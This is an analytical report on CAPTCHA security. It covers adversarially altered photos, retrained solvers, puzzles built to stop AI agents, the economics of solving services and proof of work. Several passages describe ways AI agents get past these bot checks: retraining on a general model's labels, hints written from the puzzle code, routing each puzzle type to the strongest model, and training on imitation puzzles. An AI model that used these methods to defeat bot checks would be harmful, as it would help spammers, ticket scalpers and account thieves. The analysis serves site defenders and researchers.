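The altered photographs cut the classifier's accuracy from 83.1% to 0%. But they were tuned to the classifier alone, and the general model's accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 75.0%. The classifier recovered to 65.0% after it was retrained on about 10,800 photographs with the general model's labels. It would have reached 71.0% with the true labels, so the general model's mistakes lowered the classifier's accuracy by 6 points.

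About 1,800 photographs, which Salman and Bicakci equate to some 200 puzzles, were enough for much of the recovery, bringing the classifier up to 57.0%. At the median time in their live test, one solver would take about an hour to complete 200 puzzles, not counting training. Retraining also lowered the classifier's score on ordinary photographs from 83.0% to 73.1%, so a defender who mixed altered and unaltered pictures would keep some of the benefit.

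### Twelve rounds

This first experiment tested the retrained classifier on photographs that the defender had altered to fool the old one. A real defender would respond to the retraining, so Salman and Bicakci simulated a year of monthly rounds. Each month the defender updated its copy of the solver's classifier, designed new alterations to fool that copy and used them on the solver, which then retrained.

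The defender knew the published classifier, the training data and the training procedure, but not the general model's labels. It could reproduce the order of the solver's training examples in only some versions of the simulation. The table gives average accuracy on altered photographs over the twelve months.

| Labels used for retraining | Order of training examples | Before each retraining | After each retraining |
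|---|---|---|---|
| True | Known to the defender | 28.4% | 60.1% |
| True | Secret | 52.9% | 64.2% |
| General model's, about 70% correct | Known to the defender | 58.2% | 62.3% |
| General model's, about 70% correct | Secret | 58.9% | 62.3% |

After retraining, every version averaged between 60% and 64%. The versions differ mainly in the "before" column, which gives the solver's accuracy on alterations it had not yet seen. The solver with perfect labels and a known training order did worst, because the defender had a nearly exact copy of it. The averages include some months in which new alterations cut a solver's accuracy to almost nothing until it retrained.

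It is surprising that a teacher who is wrong 30% of the time should produce a more resistant solver. The reason lies in how the defender designs the alterations. For a small change δ, the solver's error rises by roughly

*g* · δ

where *g* is the gradient of the solver's own error. The defender does not have *g* and has to use the gradient of its copy. If the two point the same way, nearly every change to a colour value adds to the solver's error. If they are unrelated, about half the changes add to the error and half reduce it, and the total comes to very little.

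Wrong labels make the two gradients differ. The general model sometimes labels a crosswalk as a bridge. When the solver trains on that label and the defender's copy trains on the right one, their internal settings change in different directions. After many rounds and thousands of photographs, the two classifiers still label most pictures the same way but have different weak points. Salman and Bicakci measured how closely the gradients matched at the end of the year, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The match was 0.42 with true labels and a known order, 0.07 with true labels and a secret order, and 0.02 with the general model's labels, even when the order was known.

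So the wrong labels help because the defender can't predict them, and a secret training order gives about as much protection. Using both adds almost nothing, as the last two rows of the table show. But the wrong labels lower the solver's accuracy on unaltered photographs by 2 to 6 points.

### The defender's unused moves

The simulated defender never targets the general model, even though the solver needs it to recover. Qwen-7B-VL is free to download, so a defender who guessed that the solver used it could design alterations against it, or against both models together. The simulation does not show how far recovery would fall if 30% of the labels were correct instead of 70%. The defender could also run Qwen-7B-VL to predict the labels, which would then no longer protect the solver, though the secret training order would still help. The attacker could respond by switching to another general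 model, and the defender would have to find out which. Alterations designed for the classifier barely affected Qwen-7B-VL, so alterations designed for one general model might not work on the next.

The recovered figures are also easy to misread because they measure accuracy on single photographs, not whole puzzles. If the solver had an independent 62.3% chance of labelling each photograph correctly, it would get all nine photographs in a grid right only 1.4% of the time. The same calculation gives a 24% pass rate for the solver's 85.4% accuracy on unaltered photographs, but in the live test the solver passed 87.9% of puzzles at the first attempt. The calculation is too pessimistic because the accuracy test requires the exact label out of many, while a real grid only requires deciding whether each photograph shows, say, a bus, so mistaking a motorcycle for a bicycle does no harm. A recovered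 solver's pass rate on altered puzzles could therefore be anywhere from poor to very good, and Salman and Bicakci did not run that test on live puzzles.

Altered photographs are a weak defence against a solver with a general model in reserve, whether or not the solver retrains its classifier. The general model was right on 75.0% of the altered photographs without retraining, ten points better than the retrained classifier, so an attacker could send it every photograph. Reading a nine-photograph grid would then take about two seconds instead of a small fraction of a second, but the median puzzle takes 17 seconds anyway. Even if a defender kept the classifier's accuracy at 0% permanently, this would mainly add to the attacker's computing costs.

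The site in the simulation also keeps showing the same kinds of object in the same kind of grid. Adding a new kind of object would not help for long if its examples all look alike. Salman and Bicakci taught the classifier to recognise taxis from ten photographs, about two puzzles' worth, and it then found 96% of the taxis in a very small test set. Boats, which range from rowing boats to yachts, were harder. After training on the six photographs available, the classifier found about 48% of the boats, and learning them made it noticeably worse at recognising the objects it already knew. A site could gain some time by choosing categories whose members look very different from one another, provided people still agree on what belongs in them.

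A change of format would be a harder test of the method. The retraining experiments use only nine-photograph grids because Qwen-7B-VL marks the edges of objects less accurately than a mid-sized specialised detector, and its labels would have made the solver worse at 16-square grids. Salman and Bicakci expect the method to extend to other puzzles, since Halligan can already solve 26 types without training. That is plausible for puzzles that a general model often solves. But the designers of newer interactive puzzles have tried to make ones that general models nearly always fail, and on such a puzzle the solver would have only its rare confirmed passes to learn from.

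## Interactive puzzles built to stop AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by operating software, such as a web browser, over many steps. It can read an instruction, take a screenshot, click or drag something and look again, so an attacker who uses one does not have to write a solver for each new puzzle. Designers have responded with puzzles that take several actions to solve, hoping that agents will make a mistake between seeing the answer and entering it.

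Luo, Li and colleagues tested agents on such puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025). Their collection has 225 puzzles of 20 types. In Bingo, for example, the visitor swaps two icons to complete a line of three, and in Place Dot the visitor clicks the far end of a path on a map. People passed 93.3% of the time. The best of nine agents, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, passed 40.0% of the time, and the others passed 5% to 25%. Each agent tried only one puzzle of each type, so one puzzle moved its score by about five percentage points and small differences between agents mean little.

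o3 often described the right goal and still failed. In Place Dot it correctly wrote that the dot belonged at the end of the path, then kept clicking near the centre of the map. In Slide Puzzle it knew that the piece had to fit the hole but could not line the two up. In an object-matching puzzle it relied on file names and page text and ignored the picture.

Luo and colleagues also asked people and models how many steps a puzzle takes. For a puzzle that required clicking four icons in order, a person counted three steps and o3 counted five, because it listed memorising the order and checking the page as separate steps. The researchers concluded that models divide tasks too finely. This is weak evidence, since counting steps on request is a different task from solving the puzzle. Still, the group got an idea from it for their next set of puzzles.

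### One gap narrows and another opens

In February 2026 largely the same group published *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, which reports that newer models had broken some of the 2025 puzzle types. On their default settings, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro passed Select Animal every time and Bingo 80–90% of the time. The Bingo result is better evidence of improvement, because only two of the nine agents tested in 2025 had solved it, while all nine had already solved Select Animal. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 solved Bingo by writing the grid out row by row, searching for a swap that completed a line, and clicking the two squares. It could check each step before taking the next.

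Progress on the full set of 20 types was slower. *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) retested three models from the 2025 test, making each one list the objects in the picture and how they were related before it acted. Pass rates rose from 20–25% to about 46% without retraining, so part of the original gap came from the software around the models. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 new test puzzles of the same 20 types. People passed 94.1% of them, and the best commercial model tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, passed 69.2%. The gap had fallen from 53 points to 25 in sixteen months, though the comparison is loose because the puzzles and the way agents controlled the page had changed.

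The February puzzles had a much wider gap, 92.9 points. They come in 27 families, each with its own rules. In six of them, shapes are concealed in visual noise and can be seen only by their motion, so a single screenshot doesn't contain the answer. Other families require the visitor to track a die as it rolls along a path, work out which cube a flat pattern folds into, or drag moving pieces into a jigsaw. People made the puzzles in two of the families. In the other 25, a program creates each puzzle together with its answer, so a site can produce as many as it likes without paying anyone to label them.

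The motion puzzles exploit a weakness of agents that process the web as a series of still images. A specialised program would probably find many of the shapes by using ordinary image processing to compare successive frames. These puzzles may therefore stop today's agents without being hard for computers in general.

The human score of 98.8% comes from 268 attempts by people with a background in computing. Eight people without that background passed 85.2% of 216 attempts, with individual scores ranging from 66.7%, for a participant in their eighties, to 92.6%. GPT-5.2 still scores about 79 points below this second group, but at the group's pass rate, roughly one in seven attempts by legitimate users would fail.

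### What the selection rule guarantees

The designers kept a family of puzzles only if Gemini 3 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model, solved under 30% of about 20 samples and people solved over 90% of ten samples, which meant all ten.

This rule guarantees a gap at the time of the trial, because the designers keep only the puzzle families in which the scores of people and Gemini 3 Flash differ by more than 60 points on the samples. A low score for the same model on the finished test therefore largely repeats the result of the filter. The samples are also small, so a family could be kept by chance. If the model's true pass rate in a family is 40%, it will still solve five or fewer of 20 puzzles about one time in eight.

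The rule applies regardless of why the model failed. Some tasks may be beyond every current model, while on others an agent may press the wrong button. In one jigsaw, which requires dragging pieces into place, the agent never dragged anything and clicked "Submit" at its sixth step. A later model, or better software around the same model, could fix that right away.

A filter based on a single model gives little assurance that other models will fail. The static jigsaw family passed such a filter, but Claude Opus 4.5, which was already available at the time, solved three of five puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus and Doubao-Seed-1.8 each solved none of 20, and GPT-5.2 solved none of five.

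Still, the gap is also wide for models that the designers did not use to filter the puzzles. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both failed over 94% of the time. In the main test, none of the six models solved any puzzle from 11 of the 27 families. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only between 0% and 4.4%, depending on the software that let it control the browser.

The evidence that extra reasoning cannot help is weaker. Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate rose with each increase in its reasoning setting, from 0.6% to 1.9%, 2.5% and 3.2%, though *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* describes this as quick saturation. The paper also finds almost no relation across puzzle families between success and the length of a run or the amount of reasoning. But Gemini 3 Flash scored zero in 19 of the 27 families, which left little variation in success to relate to either measure.

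### What a pass costs

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* concludes that attacks are "financially ruinous regardless of the compute budget". Its main example is GPT-5.2, which had the best score, 5.9%, and cost $3,122.30. The cost per pass depends on how many puzzles that money covered. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 took a reduced set of 135 puzzles because they were so slow and expensive, while the other four models took the full set of 519.

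The family scores then give the number of passes for each model.

| Model | Puzzles | Passes | Total cost | Cost per attempt | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 135 | 8 | $3,122.30 | $23.13 | $390 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 135 | 4 | $224.00 | $1.66 | $56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 519 | 6 | $50.10 | $0.097 | $8.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 519 | 5 | $28.30 | $0.055 | $5.66 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 519 | 6 | $26.60 | $0.051 | $4.43 |
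| Gemini 3 Flash | 519 | 14 | $6.50 | $0.013 | $0.46 |

The paper reports a pass rate of 3.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, which is the average of its pass rates on puzzle families of different sizes. If every puzzle is weighted equally, the rate is 2.7%. The estimated cost per pass is based on only 14 passes, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 85 cents.

An attacker would choose Gemini 3 Flash, whose passes cost 46 cents each, about 840 times less than GPT-5.2's. At that price, the puzzles would protect an account worth 20 cents but not a concert ticket that a scalper can resell for several dollars' profit. The 2.7% pass rate is also well above the 1% at which researchers called text CAPTCHAs broken, and 270 times the limit of one in 10,000 that Chellapilla and colleagues wanted.

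The perceptual gap grew from 53 points to 93 between the group's two sets of puzzles, while the cheapest pass became about four times cheaper because the price of an attempt fell faster than the pass rate. The price comparison assumes that each run in 2025 covered one puzzle of each type, as Luo and colleagues describe. On that assumption, the cheapest passes in 2025 came from DeepSeek-V3, which solved four puzzles for $7.30, or about $1.83 each.

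Mixing families of puzzles does not protect a site if one family is weak. In a further experiment, a stronger model read the code that generates and marks each family and wrote Gemini 3 Flash a hint for solving it. The "public" in CAPTCHA means that a test is supposed to withstand an attacker who has read its code. With the hints, the average pass rate doubled from 3.2% to 6.4%. The whole gain came from Red Dot, a game of clicking dots as they appear, where the rate rose from 15% to 100%. The other 26 families averaged just under 3% with or without hints. If a Red Dot attempt costs about as much as any other, passing Red Dot with the hint costs little more than a cent. An attacker who can reload the page for free until Red Dot comes up pays roughly that much to get through, however hard the other families are.

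A time limit looks like a better defence than the price. Models with high reasoning settings took between 16 and 77 minutes on a complex puzzle, while people averaged 31 seconds. But some puzzle families would need a generous limit. People averaged two minutes on a puzzle that involved matching views of a wireframe object, so a two-minute limit would turn many of them away.

### Checking the movements as well as the answer

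A site can also examine how a visitor arrived at the answer. *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"; Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) measured what this adds, using ten families of puzzles, including sliders, jigsaws and icons to click in order. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90.0% of the puzzles in plain form, the best result among eight models, and 79.2% when distracting page content surrounded them.

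Claude Opus 4.6 passed 62.0% of the harder versions, which exist for only five puzzle families. It had passed 97.8% of the plain puzzles in those five families, so its pass rate fell by about 36 percentage points with the extra difficulty. Measured from its overall pass rate of 90.0%, the drop would be only 28 points.

Scores fell most when the test checked the record of an agent's actions as well as its answer. Depending on the puzzle, it checked whether the agent had really handled the pieces, whether its clicks and drags looked plausible, and whether each change followed the rules. On the eight puzzle families with these checks, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with the checks, at 45.0%, down from 71.3%.

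These main results cover only AI models, so they measure how strict the checks are, not how well the checks separate machines from people. A check that also rejected human visitors would lower the agents' scores just as much.

Newer models soon scored higher. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng et al., October 2026) tested older and newer models on nine of the families with the action checks on. Its settings differ from those used in June, so old and new models can be compared fairly only within this study. With the same existing agent software, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 38.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 61.1%. GPT-5.4 passed 11.1% and GPT-5.5 passed 66.7%, although OpenAI published its safety reports on the two models only a month apart. With software the researchers had built for such tasks, GPT-5.5 reached 80.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 75.6%.

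This shows how quickly a selection rule can go out of date. A designer who had screened these puzzles against GPT-5.4 alone would have seen a pass rate well under the 30% limit, but the next version of the model would have passed two-thirds of them.

The action checks still rejected some correct answers. With the existing software, GPT-5.5 failed 30 of 90 puzzles, and in 13 of those it had the right answer but failed on its movements. However, these checks examine actions that the test itself recorded, and the study did not try its agents against the detectors that commercial sites use.

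### Training on the puzzles

Agents can also improve by practising. Salman and Bicakci's retraining solver needed a general model that could already read most of the pictures. When every available model fails a puzzle, an attacker needs another source of right answers, such as a program that generates puzzles.

Zhang and colleagues built such a program for the 20 types in Open CaptchaWorld and produced 50,000 puzzles, each with a sequence of browser actions that solves it. Training a 9-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on 12,000 of these puzzles (600 per type) raised its pass rate from 11.4% to 70.5%. Reinforcement learning on further puzzles, with the page's own marking as the reward, raised it to 71.7%.

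The model learned less about the puzzles than the 59-point rise suggests, because before training it usually stopped without pressing the submit button. It then averaged 56.6% on the four puzzle types that submit automatically and close to zero on the other 16. The final score is more informative. After training on a few hundred examples of each type, a small model that anyone can download did slightly better than Gemini 3.5 Flash and far better than GPT-5.4, which passed 49.4%.

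Four types accounted for about three-fifths of the remaining distance to people.

| Puzzle type | People | Trained model | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place Dot | 100% | 20.1% | 88.5% |
| Slide Puzzle | 99.5% | 43.9% | 40.0% |
| Dice Count | 83.0% | 7.3% | 22.5% |
| Patch Select | 73.5% | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| Average of all 20 types | 94.1% | 71.7% | 69.2% |

The models have different weaknesses, and an attacker can identify the type of puzzle and send it to whichever model does best on that type. Averaging the best result for each type in the main comparison gives about 80%, which leaves a gap of 14 points. Retries also help the trained model, which solved 86.8% of the puzzles when given five attempts at each.

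AI agents failed some puzzle types in one study that models solved in another. Sun and colleagues report that their agents kept failing Place Dot, Click Order and Dice Count. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 passed 88.5% of Place Dot puzzles and the trained model passed over 90% of Click Order puzzles. Dice Count, which requires adding up the dots in up to six pictures of dice, was the only type that every model still failed. It is also unpleasant for people, who got one in six wrong.

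An attacker can train a model on imitation puzzles instead of puzzles from the target site. For *CaptchaMind*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that imitate eight types of puzzle found in commercial services and earlier tests. Fifty volunteers tried to distinguish the imitations from screenshots of real CAPTCHAs and were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 16,000 imitations passed 82.9% of new ones, compared with 54.7% for the best existing method. It passed 71.0% of real puzzles, about 12 points lower. Models trained on Le and colleagues' imitation text CAPTCHAs also did worse on real ones.

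### A failed attempt and a test without attackers

A strong model can still fail badly on a single puzzle. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a press account of a transcript from an Anthropic document on security incidents. In the transcript, a Claude model so powerful that Anthropic restricted access to it had to pick the shape that did not match the others. It went over the same images repeatedly, reversed its conclusions and took so long that the puzzle expired. At another point it lost track because the puzzle had opened in a new window.

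Schneier mentions this alongside unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had solved all 48 levels of a browser game made of absurd CAPTCHAs. Neither account includes a pass rate, which matters because an attacker can tolerate a failure like the one in the transcript if it costs little money and other attempts succeed. The transcript is more useful as an example of a time limit stopping an agent that might eventually have found the answer, much as the limit on live reCAPTCHA sessions stopped Claude Sonnet 5.

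None of the puzzle studies above tested GPT-6 or its successors, but a recent model has been tested on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive test that measures reasoning and isn't used to block bots. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026 that people could solve all of its game-like environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

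AI companies compete for good scores on this test, but nobody was trying to get past a CAPTCHA. A gap that looked nearly total in March still closed in eight months, without any attacker collecting a site's puzzles. The two November scores differ by 30 points only because of the setup. For a CAPTCHA, the higher score would matter, because attackers can adapt their software however they like.

AI scores also rose on the same foundation's previous test, ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3% in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, and by then ARC Prize had moved on to a harder test. CAPTCHA designers follow the same strategy when they replace old puzzles with new ones.

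### Can designers keep renewing the gap?

A CAPTCHA has to resist AI only until the user answers it, so a family of puzzles that AI can't solve for six months is useful for six months, and the site can then replace it. Sun and colleagues recommend that sites rotate their puzzle generators and retire any family whose margin between humans and AI shrinks. They add that a new puzzle should change both the underlying rule and how the site marks answers, because a new appearance alone will not stop an agent that lists the objects and their relations.

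Finding weak families is also cheap. At Gemini 3 Flash's average price, testing a candidate family on 20 puzzles costs about 25 cents, and rerunning the full test of 519 puzzles costs $6.50. A site could run these tests whenever a company releases a new model, using the same models that most attackers would use. It could then remove a weak family the same day, as Red Dot's designers might have done after the experiment with hints.

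The best evidence for renewing puzzles is that training carries over poorly to new ones. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained passed 71.7% of puzzles from their own generator. It passed 51.0% of the original Open CaptchaWorld puzzles, which have the same types but different pictures and layouts. On the 26 types that Teoh and colleagues assembled, none of which it had trained on, it passed 20.0%. A site that switches to a new family of puzzles can therefore take away most of what an attacker gained from training on the old one. People need no retraining if the instructions are clear.

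An attacker can use a puzzle generator to train a model, with the automatic marking as the reward signal. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* presents the endless supply of puzzles as protection against memorisation, and it does stop an attacker from storing a list of answers. But a model that has seen 600 examples of a puzzle family learns the rule, and new puzzles from that family then only give it more practice, so only new families restore the gap between humans and AI.

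The imitations by Wang and colleagues suggest that keeping the generator secret slows this down only slightly. An attacker who has seen a few examples of a new family can write a program that makes similar ones. This is probably less work than the designer did, because the attacker copies a finished task, while the designer had to invent it, check that current models failed it and test it on people. The site's checks would also miss a solver that an attacker had trained in private, since they cover only models that anyone can use.

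Whether renewal works therefore depends on how long a family lasts. A site that keeps *K* families in use, each lasting *L* months, needs *K*/*L* new ones every month. If it uses 27 families that last nine months each, it needs three new ones a month, which a commercial CAPTCHA company could manage. If they last one month each, it needs 27. This calculation assumes that families fail one at a time, as they may when training breaks them. But a better general model can break many at once, as GPT-5.5 did with the action-checked puzzles, and the site would then need replacements ready.

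Nobody has yet measured *L* for the February 2026 families. The training studies used older types of puzzle, so it is not known how many of the 11 families that no model solved would still stop a model trained on a few hundred examples of each. Training does not always work, since the trained model still passed only about one in ten Patch Select puzzles and one in ten Dice Count puzzles. But Zhang and colleagues did not train the part of the model that processes images, which a more thorough attacker would also train.

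People also have to understand each new family within seconds and without practice, but avoiding everything that models can do pushes designers towards stranger tasks. The motion puzzles already load up to 9 megabytes of images each, and the people without a computing background who tried the 27 families fell short of the 90% that the designers' own rule required. Even a family that every model fails can't stop an attacker who hires people to solve the puzzles.

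## Solving services and proof of work: the price of a pass

A correct answer to a CAPTCHA shows that someone could solve the puzzle, but that person may not be the visitor. An attacker's program can fill in a sign-up form, send the puzzle to a paid worker and type in the worker's answer. This would work even against a test that people always passed and programs never did. Businesses that sell these answers are called solving services.

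### Buying and selling answers in 2010

Motoyama and colleagues studied the trade as customers and as workers. They spent about five months sending puzzles from 25 popular websites, and from reCAPTCHA, to eight services. They had no answer key, so they counted the services' most common answer as the right one. They checked about 1,000 puzzles by hand and estimated this method's error at roughly 8%. They also signed up as workers at two of the job sites that supply the labour. To avoid helping anyone break in, they paid the same service to solve each puzzle they were given, then submitted the answer they had bought.

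In one typical case, a program that opened Gmail accounts in bulk sent Google's puzzle to a service called DeCaptcher, which charged $2 per thousand puzzles. DeCaptcher passed it to a worker on its partner site, PixProfit, who earned $1 per thousand.

The eight services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand puzzles. Seven got 86–89% of answers right, and the eighth about 80%. The median answer took 14 seconds, and three-quarters arrived within 20. The most expensive service was hardly faster or more accurate than Antigate, one of the two cheapest. The researchers flooded Antigate with requests and found that it could solve at least 27 to 41 puzzles a second, which would take 400 to 500 people working at once. They estimated that the whole industry could solve about a million puzzles a day.

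Wages had fallen quickly. Advertisements offered workers as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007, $1.50 by mid-2008, $1 by mid-2009 and commonly $0.75 in 2010, as recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. At $0.75, a worker who took 12 seconds per puzzle and never waited for the next would earn about 23 cents an hour. On one job site, the average monthly earnings of the hundred best-paid workers fell from $106 in December 2009 to $47 after the site cut its bonuses. According to a guide on the same site, described by Krebs on Security (2012), the way to earn substantial money was to recruit other people to solve puzzles.

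The researchers also used puzzles to find out where the workers lived. They sent out pictures that said "Enter the current time" in 14 languages. The most common response was to retype the sentence, but 78% of the workers who gave a time were in the time zone that China uses.

Hired people also adapted quickly to new kinds of puzzle. On 8 December 2009 Microsoft introduced Asirra, which asks visitors to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs, on one of its websites. Less than six weeks later, DeCaptcher began selling Asirra solutions at $4 per thousand, twice its normal price. Its workers got 46.5% right and took a median of 39 seconds. A site that keeps inventing puzzles to stay ahead of AI can therefore raise the price of hired labour somewhat, but the workers can learn any puzzle that ordinary visitors can.

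### A toll on each account

At the lowest price in the study, a million passes cost $1,000. Motoyama and colleagues concluded that CAPTCHAs distinguish people from machines but do not keep automated visitors out, and that a site should judge a CAPTCHA by how much it reduces an attacker's profit.

They worked this out for spam, using an earlier study's estimate that one message advertising medicines earned about 0.001 cents. If a pass costs 0.1 cents, a new email account has to send about 100 messages to pay for itself. The email provider can therefore leave new accounts alone at first, provided it catches spammers before their hundredth message. Checks such as a code sent to a phone are expensive and annoying, so it makes sense to save them for accounts nearing 100 messages.

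Google was already doing something similar. It asked for a phone check only after a visitor had passed the CAPTCHA and done something suspicious, such as opening several accounts from one internet address. Gmail accounts had typically sold for $8 per thousand on the underground market but became hard to find at any price.

The figure of 100 messages is uncertain, as Motoyama and colleagues acknowledge, because it comes from a single study of spam sent directly from hijacked computers. Spam from real webmail accounts gets past more filters, and the researchers had heard that spammers could charge over 100 times as much to deliver it. At that rate, the first message would cover the price of solving the account's CAPTCHA.

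### When software displaces labour

*Broken Gates* lists 2026 prices for seven services, which range from $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved. The steep fall in prices before 2010 does not seem to have continued. Antigate, which also traded as Anti-Captcha, charged $1 per thousand in 2010, and a service called Anti-Captcha now charges $2 to $5. The puzzles have changed too much for an exact comparison, but a pass still costs a fraction of a cent.

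General AI models have cost more than that. Salman and Bicakci put the model calls for Halligan, the solver that passed about 61% of puzzles across 26 types, at $2.40 per hundred solutions, or $24 per thousand. Sivakorn and Gottlieb instead give 2.4 cents as the cost of each attempt, which would make a pass cost about 4 cents once failures are counted.

| Who or what solves the puzzle | Cost per thousand passes |
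|---|---|
| Eight services, 2010 | $1–$20 |
| Seven services, 2026 | $0.10–$5 |
| Halligan, 26 puzzle types | $24–$40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles built to stop agents | about $460 |

Teoh and colleagues, who built Halligan, tested it by signing it up as a worker at 2Captcha, one of the seven services. A task record they published lists a rate of 0.001. If that is the pay in dollars, 2Captcha paid a tenth of a cent for a puzzle that cost 2.4 cents to solve. Halligan's underlying model dates from 2024, so an attacker could probably do better today. Wang and colleagues estimated in *COGNITION* that commercial models could pass the easier puzzle types for less than 10 cents each, and that six hard types would cost ten to a hundred times more. Ten cents is little to someone opening a valuable account, but it is at least 20 times what the seven services charge.

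Suppose a solver costs *F* to build, each attempt costs *a*, and the solver passes with probability *p*. If it collects *N* passes before the site changes its puzzle, and a hired person would charge *w* for each one, software is cheaper when

*F*/*N* + *a*/*p* < *w*

In 2010 the main obstacle to using software was the cost of building it. Motoyama and colleagues' hypothetical $10,000 solver needed 20 million passes to break even, about 20 days' work for the entire industry. The owner of one service told them that he had tried software, but each solver stopped working too soon: "It is a big waste of time." With a general model, the building cost *F* is close to zero because somebody else has already built the model, but the cost per pass, *a*/*p*, has been too high.

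Cheap specialised software avoids both problems. The free models that Sivakorn and Gottlieb used against reCAPTCHA v2 needed no training and ran on an ordinary laptop, so attempts cost little more than electricity. The difference can be large on a simple puzzle. According to Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*, researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences wrote a script that turned a rotated picture upright in 0.006 seconds and solved all ten test puzzles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds and solved seven.

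Software therefore tends to replace workers one type of puzzle at a time, and this appears to have happened at the solving services. Two of the seven services return reCAPTCHA v2 answers in 4 to 11 seconds, faster than people usually solve the images. Three others take 40 to 90 seconds, which is consistent with human workers. Only two of the seven accept puzzles from hCaptcha, a competitor of reCAPTCHA. On hCaptcha's hard puzzles, one of them succeeded every time, taking a median of 83 seconds, and the other succeeded 58% of the time.

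The fast services are not always cheaper than the slow ones. One fast service charges $0.60 to $1.30 and the other charges $1 to $3, while one of the slow services charges $1.80 to $3. A service that replaces its workers with software has little reason to pass all of the savings on to customers while its competitors still pay wages, so automation may raise profits before it lowers the price of a pass.

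### What 31 seconds of labour buys

People averaged 31 seconds on the February 2026 puzzles built to stop AI agents. At an assumed wage of $2 an hour, one solution costs

31 × $2 / 3,600 = $0.017

which is about $17 per thousand. The service needs its share too. The owner whom Motoyama and colleagues interviewed kept half his revenue as profit and spent a tenth on servers, so at most 40% went to workers. On those proportions, customers would pay at least $43 per thousand. But at the 23 cents an hour that a busy worker might have earned in 2010, the labour costs only $2 per thousand. The wage matters more here than the design of the puzzle.

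The table shows what a pass costs three kinds of attacker at $2 and at $17 per thousand. The gains in the last column are illustrative, calculated by assuming that a spam account sends 500 messages at 0.001 cents each before the provider closes it, and that one stolen password in a thousand still works.

| Attack | Puzzles needed | At $2 per thousand | At $17 per thousand | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
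| Sending spam from one account | 1 | 0.2 cents | 1.7 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Reselling one concert ticket | 1 | 0.2 cents | 1.7 cents | $20 |
| Taking over one account | 1,000 | $2 | $17 | $50 |

The higher price makes the spam account unprofitable. It would barely affect the ticket seller, who would still make money even if a puzzle took an hour of a worker's time. The account thief needs a new puzzle solved for every password, so the cost adds up, and $17 would protect an account worth $10 but not one with a bank card attached. Thieves do pay in practice. *Broken Gates* cites an analysis of 22 groups that try stolen passwords in bulk, in which 65% of attacks used solving services and home internet connections rented to disguise their traffic.

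Every honest visitor also loses 31 seconds. A thousand visitors lose 8.6 hours in total, which at $20 an hour is worth $172, ten times the labour cost for a thousand fake accounts. A longer puzzle raises both figures in proportion. Governments could try to raise the price of solving by making the services riskier to run, but Princeton CITP's *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game* doubted that they could raise it enough to matter.

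### Charging computers instead of people

Proof of work requires a visitor's device to complete a calculation before it gets access, whether or not a person is present. The test does not rely on humans being better than AI at a task, so better AI cannot break it the way it breaks a picture puzzle.

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed reducing junk email by requiring the sender's computer to calculate a moderately hard function of each message. Someone sending ten emails a day would barely notice, but someone sending ten million would run out of computing time. Their scheme had a central authority holding a secret key, which would have been awkward on a network as decentralized as the internet.

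Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently in 1997, needs no authority. It uses a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a string of digits that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The sender's computer hashes the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number together. If the result doesn't begin with enough zeros, the computer changes the number and tries again. When the recipient requires *k* zeros in binary, this takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The recipient can check the answer with one calculation. Because the address and the time are part of the text, a spammer can't reuse an answer for another recipient or save it for later.

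### Laurie and Clayton's objection

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) asked how hard the calculation would have to be. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. They then calculated a limit for spammers in two ways.

If spammers buy their own computers, each machine costs about $1 a day to run, and its owner wants to earn another $1. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought this price could return if spam became scarcer. At that price, a machine has to send 2,000 emails a day to earn $2. Each email has to take 43 seconds of computing to keep the machine below that number.

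But many spammers hijack other people's computers and pay nothing for them. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million such computers. To bring spam down to 1% of legitimate email, the calculation would have to take long enough that each computer could send at most 250 emails a day.

| | Bought computers | Hijacked computers |
|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
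| Computing time per email | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit as a multiple of average honest use | 33 | 4 |
| The same, if spammers buy machines four times as fast | 8 | not applicable |

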